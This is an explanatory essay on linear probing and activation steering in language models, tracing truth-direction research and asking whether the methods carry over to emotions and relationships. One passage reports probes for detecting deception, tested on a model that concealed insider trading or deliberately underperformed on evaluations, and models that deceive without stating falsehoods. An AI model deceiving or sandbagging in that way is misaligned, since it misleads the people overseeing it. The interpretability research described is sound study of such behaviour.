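# Do linear probing and activation steering carry over from factual concepts to emotions and relationships in language models?

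## How probing and steering work, and what they showed about truth

Linear probing and activation steering are techniques for studying what happens inside a language model while it processes text. The model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it predicts the next word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as intended. Both techniques use a *direction*, an arrow in the space of possible activations along which the property should vary.

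Researchers developed probing and steering largely on facts. They now apply them to fear and calm, to empathy and trust, and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Whether the methods carry over depends on which assumptions they relied on when the target was truth, and on how well they worked even there. Truth is a convenient target because researchers can check in an atlas whether Paris is in France, and can generate the training sentences directly from a table. The methods concern what the activations represent and how that affects the output, not whether a model feels anything.

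### The steps

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. A layer takes in the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $f_\ell$ also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. This running total is the *residual stream*. Because the layers communicate by addition, a vector that a researcher adds by hand travels through the same channel as the model's own computations. And because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the end of a sentence is the first place where anything about the whole sentence can collect.

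Probing and steering start with two groups of text that differ in the property being studied and, as far as possible, in nothing else. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", sometimes with the right country and sometimes with a wrong one. Each dataset keeps to one template and one topic.

The researcher then runs the model on every text, saves the residual stream, and chooses which tokens to use. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) train a deception probe on pairs of texts that put the same half-finished fact into the assistant's reply. The standing instructions describe the assistant as honest in one text and deceptive in the other. A probe trained on activations from those instructions could separate the two versions just by detecting the word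 "deceptive". They therefore record activations only from the fact, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in their example. Its wording is identical in both versions, so any difference in the activations must come from the context. When several tokens remain, the researcher can use the last one, average over all of them, or train a small component to weight them.

The choice of layer also matters. Many researchers fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Marks and Tegmark instead used a causal test called activation patching. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true or false. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", then copied single vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of positions affected the answer: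 the city name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the final position, where the model forms its answer. The middle group seemed most likely to represent whether the whole statement is true, so they took their activations from there.

Next comes the direction itself, for which there are two standard recipes. Let $\mu^+$ be the average activation over the true statements and $\mu^-$ the average over the false ones. The *difference-of-means direction* is

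$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and a new text with activation $h$ gets the score $v \cdot h$. There is nothing to optimise. (Marks and Tegmark's name for this is mass-mean probing.) *Logistic regression* instead predicts a probability,

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The weight vector $w$ is then the direction.

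Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a sketch, which the following example puts into numbers. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. Making a statement true adds (2, 0), while a second feature, say formality, adds a multiple of (1, 1) that varies at random among both true and false statements. The averages of the true and false statements then differ by (2, 0), so the difference of means recovers the truth direction. A classifier can separate the statements better by cancelling out formality, which requires a direction at right angles to (1, 1), namely (1, −1). Logistic regression moves towards this direction, which is better for detecting truth. But (1, −1) equals (2, 0) minus (1, 1), so adding it to the residual stream raises truth by one unit and also lowers formality by one unit.

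Researchers usually test a trained probe by measuring its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but with the sign reversed, which does happen. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off. An out-of-distribution test is more demanding because it uses data built differently from the training data. On familiar templates, a probe can score well by picking up anything that happens to correlate with the label.

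Steering is the last step:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The researcher replaces $h$ with $h'$ at chosen layers and tokens, and the model continues computing from the altered value. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Different methods produce directions of different lengths, so a fair comparison requires rescaling the directions. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that $\alpha = 1$ moves the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement. Bajwa and Poesio use the same scaling and try strengths from −2 to 2.

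### Early truth probes, and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a classifier, a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, on the activations for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best of the five layers they tried, it labelled 71% of statements correctly for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B, two open models. When they gave OPT a few solved examples and asked it to judge the statements itself, it was right about 54% of the time. The activations evidently contained information about truth that OPT's answers did not reflect. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the classifier's accuracy was only 56% to 64% before they tuned its cut-off between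 true and false.

A classifier that does well on held-out topics can still fail on negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the classifier on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and got comparable accuracy. When they inserted "not" into the test sentences, accuracy on scientific facts fell from between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer, to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. They then retrained the classifier with the original facts and some negated company statements included. This should have made the task easy, but accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53% to 60%.

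The below-chance result shows that something in the activations tracked truth in plain sentences and falsehood in negated ones. It may have been word association, since "Paris" and "France" go together even in a sentence denying that Paris is in France. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would be indistinguishable from truth on ordinary training data, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Better datasets can rule out some of these but not all, because training sentences need undisputed labels, and undisputed statements tend to be widely believed.

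They also object to inferring that a model uses information just because a probe can extract it. Someone could forecast share prices accurately by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong, but those forecasts would not be the uncle's opinions. Likewise, a probe can predict truth well from information that the model does not use to represent truth. A pattern counts as a representation of truth only if the model uses it as one, and decoding alone cannot show whether it does.

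### Adding the direction back

Steering is the obvious way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The probe on the best head in LLaMA-7B classified answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output along its truthful direction at every token the model generated. Each head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so this is equivalent to adding a fixed vector there.

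Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. A fine-tuned language model graded the answers, and a human check on a related model found that the grader slightly overestimated truthfulness. A model can be truthful by declining to comment, and stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. The improvement was smaller on three other benchmarks. Li and colleagues also compared adding the probe's weight vector with adding the difference of means, and the difference of means worked clearly better. This was the first hint of a read/write dissociation, in which the direction that best detects a property is not the one that best changes behaviour.

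Marks and Tegmark answered both criticisms with the same set of experiments. For decoding, they trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others with different topics and sentence structures. In Llama-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. To control for plausibility, they also trained probes on nonfactual texts that end in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance at classifying truth where likely text tends to be false, as with negated sentences, so the truth probes were not just measuring how natural a sentence sounds.

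For steering they defined the *normalised indirect effect*. The model sees a statement and completes "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE. Let PD be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. Then, for false statements pushed towards true,

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{PD}_{\text{false, steered}} - \text{PD}_{\text{false}}}{\text{PD}_{\text{true}} - \text{PD}_{\text{false}}}$$

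If true statements average +0.6 and false ones −0.4, and steering raises the false ones to +0.3, the effect is (0.3 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.7, which means steering closed 70% of the gap. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, while 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Values slightly above 1 occur when steering overshoots.

The table gives this effect for Spanish-word statements, with directions fitted to other data.

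| Data used to fit the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text, no facts | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

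Difference of means and logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but difference of means was several times as effective at steering the 13B model. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and in the opposite task, pushing true statements towards false, logistic regression reached about 1.0 and sometimes did better. The steering advantage of difference of means therefore depends on model size.

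The direction in the last row was fitted to text with no factual content, only more and less predictable endings, yet it closed about 70% of the gap in both models. It failed as a probe for truth but steered the models toward the word TRUE almost as well as a direction fitted to true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. If that is right, a large steering effect does not establish what a direction represents, because a direction for a correlated property can have the same effect when the test data do not separate the two. It is also unclear why, in the fourth row, adding "smaller than" sentences made the probe more accurate on the Spanish statements but made steering much weaker in the 13B model.

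### Where truth directions stand now

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supplies a missing comparison by testing how much of the transfer could come from wording alone, using a classifier that sees only short word sequences and no activations. On transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words, this classifier scores 49%, which is chance, while the published probes score 97%, so that part of the case has held up well. Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" is much weaker, with the 13B probe scoring 7% and the 70B probe 55%. Since the 13B probe is wrong 93% of the time on a two-way question, it is reliably detecting something other than truth, probably whether the first number is larger. The wording-only classifier scores 0% on the same test, presumably for the same reason.

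In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) addressed the problem with negation by finding two directions where earlier work had looked for one. The first separates true from false statements in the same way with or without "not", while along the second the order flips when "not" appears. A classifier that accounts for both directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

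Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that this picture depends on the layer. They fitted linear probes at every layer of four models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on plain city statements is nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe has an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning that it almost always scores false statements above true ones, but it recovers in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that flips with "not" accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the stable direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounts for about a third. After that, the stable direction accounts for the larger share. A researcher who looks at only one layer of a model may therefore find the negation failure or miss it, depending on the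 layer.

The repair does not extend to statements that take several steps to verify. Poulis and colleagues kept the topic fixed and raised the number of steps, from "Paris is in France" to claims such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, so their truth could be decoded from the model's activations, but a probe trained on two-city claims reached only 0.57 on the same test. Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Probing worked for statements with one operation, but on those with three, even a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65. The harder statements were also longer, and the experiment could not fully separate the effects of length and difficulty. Asking the model whether a statement is correct, instead of just presenting it, also made the truth directions for simple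 facts almost perpendicular to the original ones.

Other recent studies reach similar conclusions. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the wording of statements while keeping the layer that had worked best on the originals, and concluded that truthfulness representations depend on superficial resemblance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dispute the two-way split into true and false and use a probe with more classes instead. More varied training data helps, as in a 2024 study cited by Poulis and colleagues, where probes trained on over 40 datasets transferred much better than probes trained on one. For simple recalled facts, at the right depth in a large enough model, there is a truth direction that generalises well beyond the wording it came from. These studies do not support the early hope that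 a single direction would work at any layer, under any prompt and for any kind of claim.

Much of the practical interest lies in catching deception, which is not quite the same as detecting falsehood. As Bajwa and Poesio recount, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on the honest-or-deceptive pairs described above and tested them in 2025 on a 70B model that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on evaluations. Logistic regression did best at telling deceptive replies from unrelated conversation. Bajwa and Poesio's own experiments test deception and sycophancy in one pipeline and find that the read/write dissociation does not hold for both. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that a speaker can deceive without saying anything false, and some of the three open models he tested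 did so reliably. Even an accurate probe for falsehood would miss these cases, so the property that the labels define already differs from the one people care about, even this close to the factual end.

### Correctness that could be read but not steered

All of these statements were either supplied to the model or already written out. A related question is whether the model's own reasoning will end in a right answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied this in unusual detail, first with probes and then with steering. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning that it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The task was short logic puzzles with the answers True, False or Unknown.

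Earlier versions of the study probed all the text up to the line with the final answer. An audit found that this text already contained the correct conclusion in 56% of the usable answers, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The new test stops after 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes responses that already state an answer by then. A linear probe still predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

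A probe could succeed just by detecting hard questions. To test this on a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin gave the baseline a few facts about each question, such as its length and the depth of the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Adding the activations to the baseline raised its score by 0.053, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. A stricter test controlled for difficulty by pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. This signal is real, but a simple classifier using the visible words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so much of the signal is also available in the text.

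Kirin then tested seven ways of choosing a direction to steer answers towards being correct. They included the probe's weight vector, the difference of means, the gradient of a probe's score and three small trained add-ons. Steering changed the outputs, but no method consistently improved success on held-out questions. The most promising result came from an add-on trained by trial and error to earn a reward. It scored 0.479 on 12 tasks, compared with 0.438 without steering, but a random direction of the same size achieved about half that gain, scoring 0.458.

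This is weak evidence against steering in general. Most of the tests used between 6 and 12 tasks, the steering strengths were very low, and the directions came from older probes, not from the one that read the first 48 tokens. Kirin also points to a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues that did improve long reasoning by steering. The target may matter too. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the model only had to change its verdict on a given sentence, and many TruthfulQA questions have a right answer that the model can produce under another prompt. A logic puzzle needs a chain of correct steps, and it is not obvious that a fixed vector could supply them. Kirin guesses that training never connected the readable direction to the outcome, so steering along it changes the probe's reading but not the outcome. Nobody has yet tested this by training in that connection at any scale.

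## What changes when the target is an emotion or a relationship

Whether Chicago is in Canada does not depend on who wrote the sentence, who is reading it or what mood either of them is in. Much of what made truth a workable target follows from this. Finding a direction with a probe and then steering along it, *probe-then-steer* for short, takes six things for granted:

- Something other than the wording of a text settles its label.
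- The two groups of text differ only in the target.
- One direction is enough to capture the property.
- The property belongs to the text, not to one of the people in it.
- The direction that detects the property is also the direction that changes behaviour.
- Researchers can score the outcome objectively.

Some of these assumptions already fail for truth, since negation required a second direction and good probes sometimes gave poor steering directions. More of them fail at once for emotions and relationships, and the failures are harder to notice because there is no reference, such as an atlas, to check the answers against.

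### Four targets under one word

Researchers use the word "emotion" for four different things a model might do. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "My landlord has thrown me out, and my sister thinks it's hilarious." The model might *recognise* that the message contains distress and amusement. It might *attribute* the distress to the user and the amusement to the sister. It might *express* an emotion by replying in a sorrowful tone. Or it might *act* as a desperate person would, for example by recommending the first loan it can find, while its tone stays level.

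A probe trained on stories with emotion labels can show that a model recognizes an emotion and perhaps that it attributes the emotion to a particular character. Steering experiments usually measure whether the model expresses the emotion or acts on it. A study that begins with recognition and ends with expression, for example, therefore needs evidence that the same direction serves both.

People can perceive one emotion in a piece of music and feel another. In *Sad music induces pleasant emotion* (2013), listeners used the same 62 descriptive words to rate both the emotion they perceived and the emotion they felt, and sad music could give them pleasant feelings. According to Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, psychologists often fail to distinguish the two. Someone who rates a short story may be reporting what they felt, or only which emotion word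 seems correct. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, borrows a related distinction from neuroscience, between receiving emotional information and producing emotional behaviour, and applies it to language models.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) conclude that emotion directions follow the *operative* emotion, meaning whichever emotion concept matters for the current words and the ones about to come. The directions do not continuously track how the user or the assistant feels. To find them, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. The direction for an emotion was the average activation over its stories minus the average across all the emotions. They then gave the model a message from a user who feels "really great" after taking Tylenol, a painkiller,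 and wants more. When they raised the dose in the message from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers, although nobody in the text is afraid. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also treats the findings as evidence about emotion concepts, not about complete artificial emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. Someone who judged the character's emotion only by the tone of their words would label it as calm.

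### Trust needs someone to trust

A relational variable is a property that holds between parties, so it always needs an object. Trust, for example, has at least a holder and an object, as when Anna trusts Ben. It often has a subject matter too, since Anna may trust Ben with her car but not with her secrets. Deference needs someone who gives way and someone they give way to. Many emotions also have objects, such as the dog that someone fears, but a mood like gloom can occur without one.

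In a chat, "trust" could mean the user's trust in the assistant, the assistant's trust in what the user claims, or the user's trust in a doctor they mention. If a researcher collects high-trust and low-trust conversations without fixing these roles, the difference of means averages over all of them. Swapping names tests whether a direction captures who trusts whom. "Anna trusts Ben" and "Ben trusts Anna" contain the same words, so a direction that gives both similar scores for Anna's trust in Ben is responding to trust as a topic, not to the relation. Models have partly separate directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, which suggests that they track roles to some extent.

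A "deference" direction found with a single prompt format could lump together deference to users, to experts and to developers because the prompts look alike. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a study that measured people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses, both by interview and with a checklist of traits. The two attitudes correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview. The correlation was only 0.19 when attitude to father came from the interview and attitude to boss from the checklist, and 0.08 when the methods were swapped. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to boss correlated at −0.10. Campbell and Fiske saw no evidence of a general attitude to authority, and the 0.64 came largely from using the interview for both attitudes.

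### Who settles the label, and who scores the result

Researchers who study emotion in text usually pay readers to label it. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether such readers recover what the writer meant. They had 123 social media users label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", then gave the posts to other people and to five language models. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the F1 score, which is 1 when a reader finds all of the writer's emotions and adds none, strangers averaged 0.28 and readers of the writer's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32. The models, which are now well out of date, averaged 0.40. The writers' own labels have weaknesses too, since some posts were up to a year old when they labelled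 them. Still, a probe trained on readers' labels learns to predict those labels, which suits a study of emotion recognition but makes the probe a poor guide to the writer's state.

Readers don't agree with one another either. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) analyses the labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.28 for sadness down to 0.09 for trust. Some of the disagreement arose because one assistant labelled only 184 passages and left most of the others blank. The novel may also be a poor test for trust, since it is about an old man alone in a boat. But some disagreement comes from the task itself, because a sentence can name an emotion, imply a character's state, provoke a feeling in the reader,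 or matter only because of where it comes in the story, and the instructions rarely specify which of these counts. The instructions do affect agreement. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a paper on labelling emotions in news headlines, cites work in which annotators agreed better when they took the reader's perspective.

The same difficulty arises when researchers score steered outputs. In the truth experiments, they only had to compare the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. To decide whether a reply has become more compassionate, they usually use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three language models agreed unanimously on a passage's emotion 85.2% of the time, but their majority verdict matched the majority of three human annotators only 58.1% of the time. When the models were unanimous, the match rose only to 65.8%. The humans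 were unanimous only slightly more often than 58.1% of the time, so part of the gap reflects passages with no clear answer. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), eight models of different designs also tended to favour the same readings of ambiguous dialogue.

Using several judges offers limited protection against error because they may all make the same mistake. One possible shared mistake is a bias towards negative emotions, which *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) lists among the findings of earlier evaluations. Researchers can avoid judges by counting the model's choices, such as how often it picks one of two options. These counts are objective, but researchers still have to interpret whether the emotion caused the choice.

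### How many directions an emotion needs

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether emotions are points in a space with a few dimensions or distinct categories. The best-known dimensional account uses *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and *arousal*, how intense or activated it is. Russell (1980) proposed in *A Circumplex Model of Affect* that emotion words form a circle around these two axes, running from pleasure through excitement, arousal and distress to misery, then through depression, sleepiness and contentment back to pleasure. He asked 36 students to arrange these eight words in a circle, and ten students produced exactly this order. Barrett and Russell (1999) state flatly in *The Structure of Current Affect* that describing affect takes two dimensions. Categorical accounts list from about six to more than twenty emotions.

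The number of emotion dimensions a study finds depends heavily on its method. Lin and colleagues compare two studies that showed people the same emotional videos. The first found 27 dimensions and the second found 3. In the first, participants chose from 34 emotion categories, and the researchers kept every statistically reliable dimension, however little variation it explained. In the second, participants gave ratings on 28 scales, and the researchers kept the few dimensions that explained most of the variation. Lin and colleagues, some of whom ran the second study, consider both approaches defensible. They suggest that the first captures the distinctions people can make between emotion concepts, and the second captures the main ways people's experiences vary.

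Fear and anger lie almost side by side on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and intense, though a frightened person tends to run and an angry one to attack. A fear probe trained against neutral or happy text could therefore succeed by detecting any unpleasant, intense emotion, and testing it on angry text would reveal this. A probe that requires a yes or no for each text also needs a fixed boundary between emotions, but people draw that boundary in different places. When Russell's students sorted words into groups, 21 of the 36 put "happy" under pleasure and 8 put it under excitement.

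Language models show a similar geometry. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed directions for 27 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B and looked for the main axes along which those directions differ. The strongest axis correlated with the emotions' valence at 0.89. No single axis correlated with arousal above 0.54, but a combination of several reached 0.87. Sofroniew and colleagues found comparable axes in Claude, though they note that a simple model of word meanings would probably have them too.

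Sun and colleagues then built one direction for valence and another for arousal, at right angles to each other, and steered along each. On a five-point scale, steering towards higher arousal raised the arousal of the text by up to 0.50 and barely changed its valence. Steering towards pleasantness raised arousal by 0.49, and steering towards unpleasantness raised it by 0.22. Sun and colleagues attribute these increases to language itself, since people rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words as more intense than neutral ones. So steering along one direction can also change the property linked to the other, even when the two are at right angles in the activations.

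### Correlates that can go and correlates that must stay

A *correlate* is a feature that tends to accompany the target in the data, so a probe may detect it instead of the target. Many correlates are incidental to the emotion. Stories about grief often contain funerals and the word "tears", and angry messages may be shorter or less formal than calm ones, but someone can also grieve for a lost career and write about it in plain, businesslike language. Researchers can therefore vary topic, keywords, register and length independently of the emotion, for example by using short vignettes that evoke an emotion without any emotion words.

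Other correlates are part of the concept itself. Grief is unpleasant, and trusting someone involves relying on them. If a researcher removes the unpleasantness from the grief direction, what remains may still help distinguish grief from fear, since it could represent loss. But adding it to a model might produce text about loss without sorrow, which would not express grief.

How much of this shared content stays in a direction depends on the comparison text. Sun and colleagues subtract the average for neutral text, so each of their emotion directions also contains whatever distinguishes emotional text in general from neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over all emotions, which removes what the emotions have in common but keeps valence, because emotions differ in it. Both choices are valid, but they produce different "grief" directions.

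Factual and logical targets also have correlates. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that the direction for whether an argument is valid closely resembles the direction for whether it is plausible in the layers where steering with both works best. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced a language model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name predicted at least half of the variation in the places' coordinates. The same approach separated twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, so word associations can support decoding of both locations and emotions.

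Plausibility can be separated from validity in a dataset by adding valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as "all fish can fly, a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly." With enough of these, plausibility no longer predicts validity. The same method is limited for emotions and relationships. Grief, for example, will always overlap with unpleasantness to some degree, because nobody can write many examples of pleasant grief.

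Carefully paired texts can still differ in unintended ways. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) derived its steering directions from 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing a psychological trait or state and half expressing its opposite. Probes on one set of activations separated the halves perfectly in every case, while probes on another set did so in only 0.6% of cases. The study attributes the perfect scores to the meanings of "Yes" and "No", which the first set of activations encoded along with the trait.

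### A toy model

Some invented numbers illustrate how a correlate can dominate a direction. They do not describe any real model. Let the activation for a text be

$$x = a\,y\,u + b\,c\,w + \text{noise}$$

where $y$ is the target, say grief (+1) or no grief (−1), and $c$ is an incidental correlate, say funeral vocabulary (+1) or none (−1). The directions $u$ and $w$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the correlate leaves a stronger trace than the target. Grief and no grief are equally common, and $c$ equals $y$ in 90% of texts.

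Among grief texts, $c$ averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the average activation is $u + 1.6w$. Among the others it is $-u - 1.6w$. The difference of means is therefore

$$v = 2u + 3.2w$$

which points more towards funerals than towards grief. A text's score is $v \cdot x = 2y + 6.4c$ plus noise with a standard deviation of about 3.8, and the probe predicts grief when the score is positive. A grief text with funeral vocabulary averages 8.4, well above zero, and the probe gets 99% of these right. A grief text without it averages −4.4, and the probe gets 12% right. With nine texts of the first kind for every one of the second, overall accuracy is 90%.

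The remedy is to balance the data so that funeral vocabulary appears in half the grief texts and half the others. Then $c$ averages zero in both groups, and the difference of means is $2u$.

| Direction | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy where target and correlate conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, unbalanced data: 2u + 3.2w | 90% | 12% |
| Linear discriminant, unbalanced data: 2u + 1.3w | 92% | 40% |
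| Difference of means, balanced data: 2u | 84% | 84% |

The middle row shows linear discriminant analysis, a relative of logistic regression that gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. It relies less on the correlate but still does worse than chance on the conflicting texts. Only the direction from balanced data works in both columns, but it has the lowest accuracy on data like the original, so a researcher who chose between the probes by testing them on more such data would reject it.

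Adding $v$ to an activation moves it 2 units towards grief and 3.2 units towards funerals. If the rest of the model responds equally to a unit of either, about 62% of the change comes from funerals, a correlate of grief. The output mentions many coffins and black coats, and an LLM judge may well score it as grief.

Balancing works only if the researcher has thought of the correlate and has texts in which the target or the correlate appears without the other. If $c$ stands for unpleasantness instead of funeral vocabulary, there are hardly any such texts, so $c$ equals $y$ throughout and the difference of means is $2u + 4w$. Because unpleasantness is part of grief, it is not an error for the direction to include $w$.

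### Whether the output follows

The toy model assumes that a step along $u$ affects the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested when this holds for 24 families of binary concepts. It measured each concept's *linear accessibility*, roughly how well the concept shows up when the activation is mapped directly to the model's output vocabulary, skipping the remaining layers. Across five models, the correlation between this measure and the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. At layers where a concept was present but not aligned with the output, steering had no effect.

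The explanation is that the final step from activations to words is nearly linear. If $C$ stands for that step and $d$ for the added direction, then

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

and the effect of steering depends on $C(d)$, the words that the direction itself favours. In this respect some emotions may be easier targets than truth. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "sad" direction directly raises the probability of words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely". That favours expression, the target that word choice reveals most readily. Deference has a less obvious vocabulary, since it often consists in giving a different answer, and there is less reason to expect its reading and writing directions to coincide.

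### Validating a measure without an answer key

Psychologists have long had to measure things they could not check directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced *construct validity* for cases where no single criterion fully defines the quality of interest. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Keeman applies the same reasoning to emotion probes, comparing a probe that works only when the text contains emotion keywords to a depression screener that catches only patients who say "I am depressed".

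Cronbach and Meehl also distrust results that are too good. Items on a children's intelligence test should correlate with age, but an item with a correlation of 0.95 would be suspect because it would measure little except age. A perfect score from an emotion probe should raise similar suspicion, as the "Yes" and "No" case shows. The parallel is not exact, because researchers write their contrasting texts to be clear-cut, so some probes should separate them easily.

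Campbell and Fiske turned this reasoning into a procedure. They argue that every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. *Convergent* validity requires different methods to agree when they measure the same trait. *Discriminant* validity requires measures of different traits not to correlate too strongly, even when they share a method. In one early study they reanalyse, the method mattered far more than the trait. Schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but peer ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test.

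For probes, the method includes the format of the texts and the source of the labels. A researcher could train separate fear and anger probes on stories and on dialogues. The two fear probes' scores should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the scores of the anger probe trained on the same format. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical reports about their own states, uses the convergent half of this approach, which checks whether different measures of the same state agree. It checked its probes by steering along them while another model judged the replies, and separately by instructing the model to express one end of each scale. A discriminant check would also test whether steering along one state's direction leaves neighbouring states unchanged.

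Steering provides evidence that the test designers Cronbach and Meehl wrote about could not get, since nobody can add anxiety directly to a student and observe the effect. Steering still needs to be paired with discriminant evidence, which shows that a direction represents the intended concept rather than a different one, because even the direction Marks and Tegmark derived from text without facts steered well.

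## Decoding emotions when words and topics are controlled

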